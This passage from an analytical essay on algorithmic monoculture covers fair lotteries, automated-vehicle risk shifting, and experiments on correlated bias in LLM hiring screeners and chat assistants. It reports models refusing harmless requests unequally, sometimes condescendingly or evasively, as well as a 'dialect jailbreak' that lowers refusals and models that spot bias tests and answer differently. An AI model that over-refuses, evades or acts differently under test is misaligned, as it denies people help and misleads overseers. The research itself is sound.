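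Broome thinks that if equal claims require equal chances, it is implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance at all. He therefore proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims. Jain, Creel and Wilson apply this to machine learning in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), arguing that stronger claims should not completely override weaker ones.

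Broome's theory gives critics of monoculture only limited support, for two reasons. First, it treats fairness as purely comparative. As *Treating Broome Fairly* emphasises, Broome thinks equal claimants who all get nothing have been treated with perfect fairness, so the theory doesn't support the idea that exclusion is bad in itself. Second, other considerations can outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) holds that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that one should save the five without tossing it.

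Hedden and Raghavan also reply that a shared algorithm can involve chance, because firms experiment with their software, while separate algorithms may involve none if their rankings and the order of hiring are fixed. They add that applicants differ in merit, so their claims to a job are unequal, and perhaps fairness requires giving the job to the strongest claimant. Broome's argument to the contrary relies on continuity, which is persuasive for near-ties but has little bearing on candidates who are far apart.

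In their remaining reply, they grant Broome's theory. Suppose the fair chances for two candidates are 0.9 and 0.1. A system that gives them chances of 1 and 0 is off by 0.1 for each, while one that gives them 0.5 and 0.5 is off by 0.4. So a system with no real lottery can be closer to the fair one than a system that gives everybody a chance. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the numbers. If the fair chances were 0.7 and 0.3, equal chances would be closer, and at 0.75 and 0.25 the two systems would be equally close. The example therefore fits candidates of very different merit, but not Alice and Juan.

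Fairness also depends on when applicants' chances are measured. In Peng and Garg's simulated market, a shared score gave applicants chances of a job exactly in proportion to their merit, while many independent scores gave nearly all the jobs to the stronger half. Judged by these chances, the shared score is fairer by Broome's standard. But these are the chances applicants have before the algorithm makes its error about each of them. Once a vendor has fixed a rule that marks down Williams graduates, a graduate it rejects has no chance at any firm that uses the rule.

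The critics' case is therefore strongest if applicants must still have a chance after the vendor has fixed the rule, if they are nearly equal in merit, and if an alternative is easy to adopt. It is weakest when candidates differ widely in merit and compete for a fixed number of jobs. Creel's condition is much easier to satisfy when places are not limited, as with opening a bank account.

### Small shifts of risk on the road

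Hedden and Raghavan's point about merit has no obvious equivalent in road safety, because a cyclist and a car passenger seem to have equal claims not to be injured.

Discussions of self-driving cars often start from the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, propose a statistical version that needs no emergency. A car driving between a cyclist and a lorry must take some position in its lane, and giving one more room leaves less for the other. The effect on a single trip is tiny, but over millions of trips it adds up to injuries.

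In a hypothetical example, cars pass between a cyclist and a lorry a billion times a year, involving 1 million cyclists and 10 million car occupants.

| Who drives, and where | Cyclists injured | Occupants injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, in varied positions | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Automated fleet, closer to the cyclist | 48 | 10 | 58 |
| Automated fleet, closer to the lorry | 30 | 29 | 59 |

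Both automated rules cause fewer injuries than human drivers do. They differ by only one injury in total, but by 18 in the number of cyclists injured. On any one pass, the extra risk to the cyclist is 18 in a billion, far too small for crash investigators to notice. Over a year, the rule that minimises total injuries gives each cyclist a 48 in a million risk of injury, compared with 1 in a million for each occupant.

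A regulator who looked only at total harm would approve both rules, because both reduce it. The German ethics code that Bonnefon and colleagues quote makes licensing automated cars depend on such a reduction. Human drivers also put cyclists at risk, but some leave more room than others. A software update can move every car in a fleet to the same side at once, though it can move them back just as easily.

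Hin-Yan Liu warned in *Structural Discrimination and Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that copied code would consistently shift benefits and burdens between categories of people. Liu (2018), in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, develops this argument with an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin. A car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Minimising harm means hitting the one with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. A single driver could defend either choice, but a fleet that always hit the rider with the helmet would place the danger on people who had taken precautions. Likewise, a car that protects its occupants by hitting the lightest object would put children at higher risk, even without any rule about age.

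Liu adds that this can happen even if fleets don't share code, since learning systems with similar goals and constraints may converge on the same behaviour. Liu expects anti-discrimination law to miss the pattern because each decision has a defensible aim and nobody intends the overall result. The argument is conceptual and includes no injury data. Liu acknowledges that engineers expect unavoidable crashes to become rare. This weakens the motorcyclist example, but it weakens the statistical version much less because that version concerns ordinary driving.

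Commercial pressure could lead manufacturers to favour the customers inside the car. Liu observes that the person deciding in the original trolley problem has nothing at stake, whereas manufacturers and occupants do. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020), cites a 2016 study indicating that most consumers would prefer to buy cars that systematically put occupants first. Berkey argues that manufacturers should distribute risk fairly as well as reduce it, which rules out programming cars that way. If fairness can be outweighed, as Broome thinks, a large enough reduction in injuries might still justify an unequal rule. Preventing one injury overall, as in the table, looks like a poor reason to injure 18 more cyclists.

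A fleet can also shift risk through detection failures. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, Moura's policy brief for a US disability rights organisation, discusses bias against disabled people in how cars detect pedestrians and behave in collisions. If a shared detection model is slow to recognise wheelchair users, they face the same delay from every car that runs it, and they cannot choose which cars they meet.

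## Experiments on language models that screen job applicants

A rejected job applicant can try another employer, but this helps less if the next employer's software evaluates applicants the same way. Researchers test for this by giving many models the same questions or the same applicants and counting how often the models agree. Most recent experiments use language models, which can read a CV and a job description as ordinary text.

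### Shared training data and shared base models

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues ran an early test of their *component-sharing hypothesis*, that systems built from the same parts will fail the same people more often.

One experiment tested the effect of shared training data on several models, each of which made a different prediction about the same people, such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from one sample of people or each learned from its own sample of the same size, drawn from the same population. Error rates were nearly the same either way, but models that shared a sample were generally more likely to be wrong about the same person. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the samples grew, because large samples of one population are much alike.

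In US census data, the errors were concentrated on particular individuals far more than on racial groups, so an analysis by race alone would have missed most of the effect. Some of the errors might help the person, so the result is more about shared mistakes than shared rejections.

The tests of a shared base model gave mixed results. In one, models predicted whether celebrities in photographs wore earrings or a necklace. Some were built on CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, and others were trained only on the celebrity photographs. Contrary to the hypothesis, the models trained from scratch failed on the same photographs as one another more often than the models built on CLIP did. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that CLIP's broad training kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity collection.

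Models built on a shared base had more similar failures when developers added only a small final layer than when they retrained the whole model. With text, however, a method that changed less than 0.1% of the shared model's parameters gave results about as varied as full retraining did. So knowing that two vendors use the same base model is not enough to predict how often they will reject the same people.

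### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues' figure of 60% agreement on wrong answers comes from 71 models on one leaderboard. On a second leaderboard, 349 openly available models answered about 12,000 questions, most with ten options. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Every pair of models agreed more often than guessing would predict.

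Kim and colleagues then used regression to find what predicts agreement. On the first leaderboard, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, and making either model one standard deviation more accurate raised it by about 5. On the second leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8. Some agreement had no visible cause. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any link.

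Shared mistakes also make it harder to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had a model grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. An employer that has a second model review the first one's rejections could miss errors for the same reason.

For the hiring test, the researchers rated 450 pairings of a CV and a job description by hand and defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and theirs. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation was not clearly different for models from the same company. The true correlation is probably lower, because any mistake in a human rating adds the same error to every model.

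In the simulated hiring by 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview when the firms used randomly chosen language models. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have got none. Variety among the models therefore prevented most of the systemic rejection. It made little difference whether the firms chose from all 20 models, from one company's models or from the newest models.

Some of those rejections were probably correct. The CVs came from people in three fields (general IT, web development, and consulting or finance), and all the firms were hiring for the same post. Many applicants must have been in the wrong field for it.

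Two 2026 experiments on other tasks got different results for Claude and Gemini. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions. It reports an average correlation of 0.77, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most of the ten models also made very similar errors across 62 questions, but the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, correlated at only 0.12. Two models can apparently make similar errors on one kind of task and very different errors on another, so an employer cannot infer from general benchmarks that two vendors will judge applicants independently.

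### Ten models before and after post-training

Models could agree because they all identify good applicants or because they all disfavour the same groups. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They tested two versions of ten open models from ten developers, including Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and IBM's Granite 4. The base version had only been trained to predict text, using a very large collection of it. The other had also gone through *post-training*, further training that shapes a model's behaviour, for instance by showing it good answers to instructions.

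The researchers generated job vacancies and applicant profiles in 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, using patterns from real job advertisements and online career profiles. Each profile listed a name, a job title, a degree, a school with a graduation year, and a few skills. The model received a vacancy and two profiles and had to choose one applicant to interview.

In each pair of applicants, one stayed the same while the other appeared in eight versions. The versions combined names typical of Black or White men or women with graduation years implying an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. Each occupation had ten pairs, and the model judged each version 20 times, with the varied applicant listed first in half the trials. With 76 occupations, this makes 76 × 10 × 8 × 20 = 121,600 calls per model. An applicant's *callback rate* is the share of the 20 trials in which the model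 chose them.

To measure correlated bias, Bone and colleagues subtracted the young White man's callback rate from that of every other version of the same profile. If a model chose him in 14 of 20 trials and the older White man in 12, the difference for the older man was −10 percentage points. They then rescaled these differences within each pair of applicants and measured how closely any two models' patterns matched. Because of the rescaling, the result shows whether two models favour the same groups but not how strongly.

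The researchers also measured how correlated the models' judgements were on everything in a profile other than race, gender and age. For each model, they averaged a profile's callback rate over all eight versions. This cancels out the effects of those three traits, leaving how favourably the model rated the rest of the profile compared with the rival's. They call the correlation between models on these averages the residual correlation.

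Post-training raised the residual correlation by 0.377 on average and the bias correlation by 0.092. Most of the new agreement was therefore about something other than race, gender or age. Bone and colleagues think it was mainly about qualifications, because the post-trained models' choices depended more on how well an applicant's profile matched the vacancy. The table shows these increases and the effect on systemic rejection. An applicant counts as systemically rejected here if at least nine of the ten models chose them in fewer than half the trials.

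| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in callbacks explained by match to the vacancy | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation explained by race, gender and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Older applicants' callback rate compared with younger | −2.1 points | −5.7 points |
| Systemic rejection, all applicants | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Systemic rejection, least affected group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Systemic rejection, most affected group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

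If each model had an even chance of rejecting each applicant and the models decided independently, at least nine of ten models would reject the same applicant about 1% of the time. If the models always agreed, the figure would be 50%. The post-trained models fall between these extremes and are further from independence than the base models.

The difference between groups depends on the measure, as it did in the ten-employer example. After post-training, the gap between the most and least affected groups grew from 5.4 points to 9.5, while the ratio between their rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training made inequality worse. That is true of the gap, and therefore of the number of people affected, but not of the ratio.

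Age accounts for most of that gap. Among post-trained models, the rate of systemic rejection averaged 20.1% for the older groups and 14.5% for the younger ones. Each profile appeared in all eight versions, so differences in qualifications cannot explain this difference. The penalty for older applicants grew in eight of the ten models, and after post-training it ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. An average penalty of 5.7 points on a callback rate near 50% gives an impact ratio of about 0.9, which would pass the four-fifths rule.

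The effects of race and gender were less consistent. Post-trained models tended to favour Black and female applicants slightly. On average, post-training shifted the models in favour of Black applicants, but almost all of that shift came from Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose base versions had marked Black applicants down by about 7 points.

The developer of one model, Olmo 3, has published versions from several stages of its post-training. The penalty for older applicants rose from 5 points to 10 during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and hardly changed afterwards. The model's ability to match applicants to vacancies also improved most during this stage. This suggests a trade-off between accuracy and fairness to older people, but the evidence comes from only one model.

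The experiment is good evidence that models from different companies can share a bias, but weaker evidence that the rest of their agreement reflects merit. It measures how well an applicant matches a vacancy by the similarity of the words in the profile and the vacancy, which explains only a sixth of the variation in post-trained models' choices. The models might also agree about a college or a job title for no good reason, and this would count towards the residual correlation because the averaging removes only the effects of the three traits that the researchers varied.

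The rates of systemic rejection also don't predict joblessness. Each model had to choose one of two people, so whenever nine models rejected an applicant, all nine chose the rival. In a real job market, that applicant could face weaker rivals elsewhere, and employers would be filling different jobs. When Bone and colleagues had the models rate single applicants from 1 to 10, systemic rejection was below 1% for every group with base models and between 47% and 55% with post-trained ones. Older applicants again did worse, but the overall rate clearly depends on how the researchers ask the question and where they set the threshold for rejection.

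The experiment has other limits. The profiles did not include full CVs, and older applicants were not given longer careers than younger ones. The models had 14 to 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics processor, and all received the same instructions. No employer, recruiter or vendor took part, so the experiment leaves out human review and the adjustments that vendors make for each client.

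### Swapping names on more recent commercial models

Developers of the leading commercial models rarely release base versions, so researchers test the finished models by changing a name or another detail on otherwise identical applications. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles each, following the design of the field experiment that sent 83,000 applications to large US firms. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, approved applicants with typically White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. All 13 later models favored applicants with typically Black names. In seven of them, the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested, and it ranged from 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points.

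Most later models also favoured women. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, at 5.8 points. Because it approved only about a quarter of applicants, the impact ratio for men was roughly 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. GPT-5.4 mini, the newest OpenAI model in the test, had no clear gap by race or gender.

A single 2023 model is weak evidence for a change between generations of models. The agreement among the 13 later models, from eight companies, matters more here, because using different models protects a group only if their biases differ.

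OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had almost no average gap by race, but in nearly 12% of pairs of applicants who differed only in name, it approved one and rejected the other. The cases favouring White names and those favouring Black names almost cancelled out. Some of these differences may be noise, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. The rest are arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense, and a comparison of group averages cannot detect them.

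Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race and gender was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. To check that the method could detect bias, the researchers planted artificial biases in the triage data and reliably recovered the larger ones.

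Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models recognise simple tests of bias. When four applications differed only in the names, the models ranked them all equal, and when asked afterwards, they described 89% of these requests as tests of bias. The models also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. Getting a usable ranking required disguising the test by mixing applications of different quality.

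In the disguised rankings, the effect of being listed first was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect, though the data are also consistent with the two being equal. This advantage is spread at random if every employer sees applicants in a different order, but the disadvantage could build up for people whom a hiring platform always lists last.

These results hold for short, plain instructions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found minimal bias in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a simple test. Adding a real company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates produced gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. The gaps always favoured Black and female applicants, even though every prompt warned against bias. Asking the models to explain their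 decisions did not expose the bias, because they gave neutral-sounding reasons. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested are newer, so it is unclear whether they would pass this more realistic test.

Removing names from CVs does not necessarily stop a model from treating groups of applicants differently. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) describes an experiment with anonymised CVs that differed only in the languages listed. All four models treated the language groups differently, even though the experiment excluded jobs with a language requirement.

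Vohra and Ravikiran did not vary age, the trait that mattered most in Bone and colleagues' results, and other evidence on age points the opposite way. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that nine of ten models leaned towards older workers when asked whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers. In another experiment, ChatGPT wrote CVs for 54 occupations under male and female names and then scored them. It made the women younger and less experienced and gave their CVs lower scores, according to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*. Walsh, describing the same research for the University of California, adds that ChatGPT rated older men as more qualified.

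Differences in study design may explain the conflicting results. A model's general statements about older workers need not match its choices between two applicants, and an older man's CV may score well because it lists more experience. Bone and colleagues changed only the graduation year, which is closer to what the law means by age discrimination, but their profiles gave older people no credit for experience.

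### Applicants who write without the right AI

A shared preference can also burden people whom bias audits do not count as a group, such as those who write their own CVs. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI was common and had seven language models produce their own versions. When judging the CVs, most models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs.

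Models were less consistent in preferring their own writing to another model's. A later experiment, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), reports a consistent ranking of which models write the most successful cover letters, largely shared by the models that judge them. The judges often rewarded or penalised the same features of style unanimously. Letters from models that people run on their own computers did systematically worse. These results suggest that self-preference is not the only effect. If it were, employers using different vendors would favour different applicants, which would spread the advantage around.

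An applicant who writes unaided or uses one of these models could therefore be at a disadvantage with every employer, even if the employers use different vendors. Neither experiment used records of real applications, so the size of the disadvantage in practice is unknown. It would be larger for people who cannot pay for the favoured models or do not know which ones to use.

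## Experiments on chat assistants that treat askers differently

Chat assistants allocate help rather than jobs. They answer some requests fully, add warnings to others and refuse the rest. An assistant's developer shapes this behavior in training, so all its users face the same refusal threshold, level of caution and style of advice. Anthropic's description of its model's decisions as policies therefore fits any widely used assistant.

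A refusal threshold works much like the cutoff score in a hiring model. The assistant in effect estimates from the text it receives how likely a request is to cause harm, and refuses if the estimate is too high. Everyone faces the same threshold, but if one group's harmless requests look more like harmful ones, that group gets more wrongful refusals.

To look for such differences, researchers adapt the method of the hiring experiments and change only what the model can tell about the person asking. The imaginary user may state an identity or suggest one through a name or writing style. The results depend heavily on which signal the researchers use.

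### Refusals

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, ran an early large test on GPT-3.5, a model that is now long out of date. Each of more than 225,000 conversations opened with a short introduction from an imaginary user, followed by a request for political arguments or prohibited information. The model tended to refuse requests for arguments the user was likely to dislike. It refused conservative-leaning requests from 44% of conservatives and 76% of liberals, and liberal-leaning requests from 68% of conservatives and 40% of liberals. It also refused requests for prohibited information more often when the user was young, female or Asian-American, and 5% more often when the user was a fan of the Los Angeles Chargers rather than the Philadelphia Eagles.

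These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused for some trial users but not others. GPT-3.5 also wrote the introductions, five per group. When the researchers compared two sets of introductions for the same racial group, the model refused requests for prohibited information at significantly different rates for the two sets. The gaps by age, gender and race on those requests may therefore partly reflect which introductions were used.

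In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.61% without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% in both cases. Claude refused questions on topics including anatomy and female health for less educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered such questions correctly for other users. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users.

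Later evidence suggests that many models, though not all, have come to refuse less often. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models, assigning each a persona, such as a Black or a disabled person. When asked to judge how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Refusals rose in Google's Gemma models, from 0.2% for an early 7B version to 13% for a later 9B one. Refusals averaged about 15% for the Black persona and 4% for the able-bodied one. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the choice of model and task mattered more than the persona, and that earlier work had probably overestimated the effect of personas. Because the models were playing the personas themselves, the experiment is only indirect evidence about how models treat users.

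In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) varied the user's stated identity instead. They asked Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who introduced himself as a Black man than one who introduced himself as a White man. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals cited a policy. In the rest, it evaded the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt when the user had already supplied it, so a test that counted only explicit refusals would have missed nearly all of the difference.

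Haq and Saldías also removed the introduction and wrote the instruction in African American English or Singapore English. Gemma then refused far less often, which they call a "dialect jailbreak". But Gemma also gave few evasions when the instruction was in standard English with no introduction, 95 compared with 116 for African American English and 16 for Singapore English. For Black users, then, stating an identity raised refusals, but writing in dialect did not lower them below the level for standard English. Dialect users did get slightly more negative answers, by at most about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

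A refusal can also depend on whom the question is about. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini neutral prompts about social groups in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts, including 17.8% of those that contained the phrase "Black person", and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused no prompts. The researchers think particular English phrases triggered GPT-5.2's refusals. People who often ask about their own group would get such refusals more often, even if the model had no information about them.

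### Quality of answers

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also scored the models' answers. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all did significantly worse when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native speaker, and worst when it described someone who was both. On 1,000 science questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell only slightly, and the drop was not statistically significant. Some of the biographies were caricatures written by a language model, so the effect on real people may be smaller.

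A newer experiment, *Lost in Translation* (2026), tested 34 open models on 190,911 writing requests that differed in English fluency but not in meaning, with no biography of the asker. Each extra point on a four-point scale for one aspect of fluency was associated with an extra 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale of answer quality. If the effect is constant across the scale, moving from the bottom to the top adds at most about 0.4 points. A gap of that size would be hard to notice in one answer, but a person who writes less fluent English would face it with every request. Vocabulary and the organisation of the request mattered more than surface mistakes, so a spelling checker would probably close little of the gap.

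OpenAI found much smaller differences when it varied only the user's name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) took real ChatGPT conversations and generated new responses as if the user had a different name, comparing two genders and four racial groups across six models. It found no statistically significant difference in response quality. A second model rated fewer than 0.1% of response pairs as showing a harmful gender stereotype. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate, above 2% when users asked for a story.

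The results are compatible, because a first name gives a model much less information about someone than a biography or a page of their writing does. Eloundou and colleagues note that their method misses differences in how groups write and what they ask about. Their results are reassuring about names, but people with the same name can still get answers of different quality.

Dialect can change how a model judges a writer as well as how it answers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, asked models to make hypothetical decisions about people based only on how they spoke. The models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, to convict them and to sentence them to death. Training with human feedback did not remove the prejudice, and could mask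 it by making a model's explicit statements about African Americans more positive. The models are now old, and they were judging speakers rather than responding to their requests for help, but the experiment shows why a developer should not rely on tests that state a person's race outright.

### Advice

Advice can do more damage than a refusal, because the user may act on it. In the largest experiment on medical recommendations, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social identity. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results, which showed differences between groups that clinical guidelines did not justify. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.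 They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups, and they recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients.

All nine models showed these patterns, so a patient or hospital would not have avoided them by switching from one to another. But most questions to a chat assistant don't resemble a case summary that labels the patient's identity.

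Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested models in conditions closer to ordinary use. They added one new question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people of known age, gender and ethnicity. The questions covered medicine, law, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts, and the right answer never depended on who was asking. Llama 3 answered Black and White users significantly differently on nearly half of the medical questions. Both Llama 3 and Qwen 3 were less likely to tell older people than younger people to see a doctor for the same symptoms, and less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits.

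The differences behind that "nearly half" were mostly small. Each comparison drew on thousands of conversations, so even a tiny difference was statistically significant, and the researchers had selected the medical questions on which each model was least certain. The average shifts by gender and ethnicity were mostly about 0.1 or less in log odds. A shift of 0.1 moves a 50% chance by about 2.5 percentage points. The largest difference in recommended salary was just over $400.

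Kearney and colleagues also compared the two models' biases, which bears on whether a second opinion from another assistant helps. Across demographic groups, the direction of the biases correlated at 0.68 for medical advice and 0.81 for political facts, but −0.52 for legal information. If one model disadvantaged a user on a medical question, the other would tend to do the same, whereas on a legal question it would tend to err in the opposite direction.

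Doctors are biased too, so models should be compared with them. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), researchers changed the gender or writing style in medical cases without changing the clinical content, and the models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did. A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on one decision fell from 0.953 to 0.736 when the patient's message used colourful language. The two figures come from different mixes of cases, which may account for some of the fall. But MedGemma, a medical model, sometimes did better with the altered wording.

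These experiments look for different treatment of people who should get the same advice. The opposite error is to give everyone the same advice when their needs differ. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied this error in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, using 15,555 health conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of each response, first without and then with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations.

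When conversations were judged without the user's profile, about one in five contained a high-risk response. Among conversations for which a profile existed, taking it into account raised the high-risk share by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of those that had looked safe proved unsafe for that user. The assessment of fitness advice changed most. Depending on the country, between 28% and 38% of fitness conversations were high-risk without the profile, and between 55% and 68% were with it. Exercise that is fine for a healthy adult can injure someone who has recently had surgery.

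Once the rater saw the user's profile, responses to users aged 36 and over were about 1.5 times as likely to move into the high-risk band as responses to users aged 18 to 25. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to older users disclosing more illnesses and medicines, not to ChatGPT treating them differently. A uniform style of advice therefore produced unequal risk, a pattern that comparing answers to identical questions cannot reveal. The data cover paid volunteers, and the language model's ratings measure risk, not injuries.

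### Who bears the false positives of a cautious rule

More caution would prevent some of these harms but cause other mistakes. For example, OpenAI said in *Building towards age prediction* that it would treat users as under 18 whenever it was not confident of their age, and give adults ways to prove their age. It announced the rollout in January 2026, in *Our approach to age prediction*. Since August, the company has been moving accounts that it thinks belong to minors into ChatGPT for Teens, which, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT for Teens*, avoids romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings.

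IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's help page, lists the signals the company uses to predict age, including the topics a user discusses, what time of day and how often they use ChatGPT, and how old the account is. The system can flag adults as under 18 even if they gave a date of birth. They can then submit a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona, to verify their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who objected to handing over more personal details because of the system's mistake. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* advises users to check whether verification is available for their account, which implies that some adults cannot use it.

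The signals make some adults more likely to be flagged than others. For example, an adult who returns to school might discuss the same topics as a teenager, at the same hours, from a new account. Suppose a service has 90 million adult users, 10 million of whom use it roughly as teenagers do. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Adults with teenager-like use | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
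| Number of users | 10 million | 80 million |
| Wrongly flagged | 1 million (10%) | 800,000 (1%) |
| Wrongly flagged and never verified | 300,000 (30% of those flagged) | 40,000 (5% of those flagged) |
| Share of the whole group left in teen mode | 3% | 0.05% |

The overall false-positive rate is 2%, but the first group, which makes up one in nine adults, receives more than half of the wrongful flags. The appeal process widens the gap. The group's members are ten times as likely as other adults to be wrongly flagged, and sixty times as likely to stay in teen mode, because in the example they are also less likely to verify. They might lack an identity document or distrust a company that asks for one. An audit of the age model alone would find only the tenfold difference.

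For most adults mistaken for teenagers, the loss is modest, since teen mode mainly restricts violent, sexual and romantic material and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. Developers could reasonably accept many such errors to protect teenagers in danger, but only if the protection works.

Evidence on whether treating teenagers differently protects them is mixed. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated conversations between chatbots and distressed adolescents, and found that instructions written with teenagers in mind reduced safety failures from 43.3% to 24.9%. The chatbots still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, whose testers posed as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent. They discussed self-harm or hiding an eating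 disorder for up to an hour, and ChatGPT did not alert the parent. Fowler works with the group and wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes these problems. If the tests are representative, the extra caution burdens some adults without protecting some of the teenagers it is meant for.

The reply that caution protects the groups it burdens is stronger when those groups are defined by dialect or language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that safety systems wrongly flag harmless dialect because they react to words and grammar, and that they miss real abuse in languages with little training data for the same reason. Reducing a filter's sensitivity would spare dialect speakers some wrongful flags but leave them less protected from abuse. Raising its sensitivity in a poorly covered language would silence more of that language's speakers. The researchers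 found that one of five systems made both errors in the same language. Reducing both would require a system that better distinguishes abuse from ordinary speech, because changing the threshold only exchanges one error for the other.

### Correcting a shared rule once for everyone

A developer can correct a shared rule everywhere at once, which isn't possible with millions of human advisers. OpenAI's study of names supports this, since Eloundou and colleagues found that post-training made biases 3 to 12 times smaller. The fall in Llama's refusals, from 87% to 0.1%, also reached everyone who moved to the newer model.

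Training can reduce a chat assistant's refusals without dividing the remaining ones more equally between groups. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models were asked to judge the writers of tweets. Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of requests with tweets in African American English and 39% with tweets in standard English. After training designed to make it treat the dialects alike, it refused 5.46% and 2.85%. The gap narrowed slightly, from 3 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio between the two rates rose from 1.1 to 1.9.

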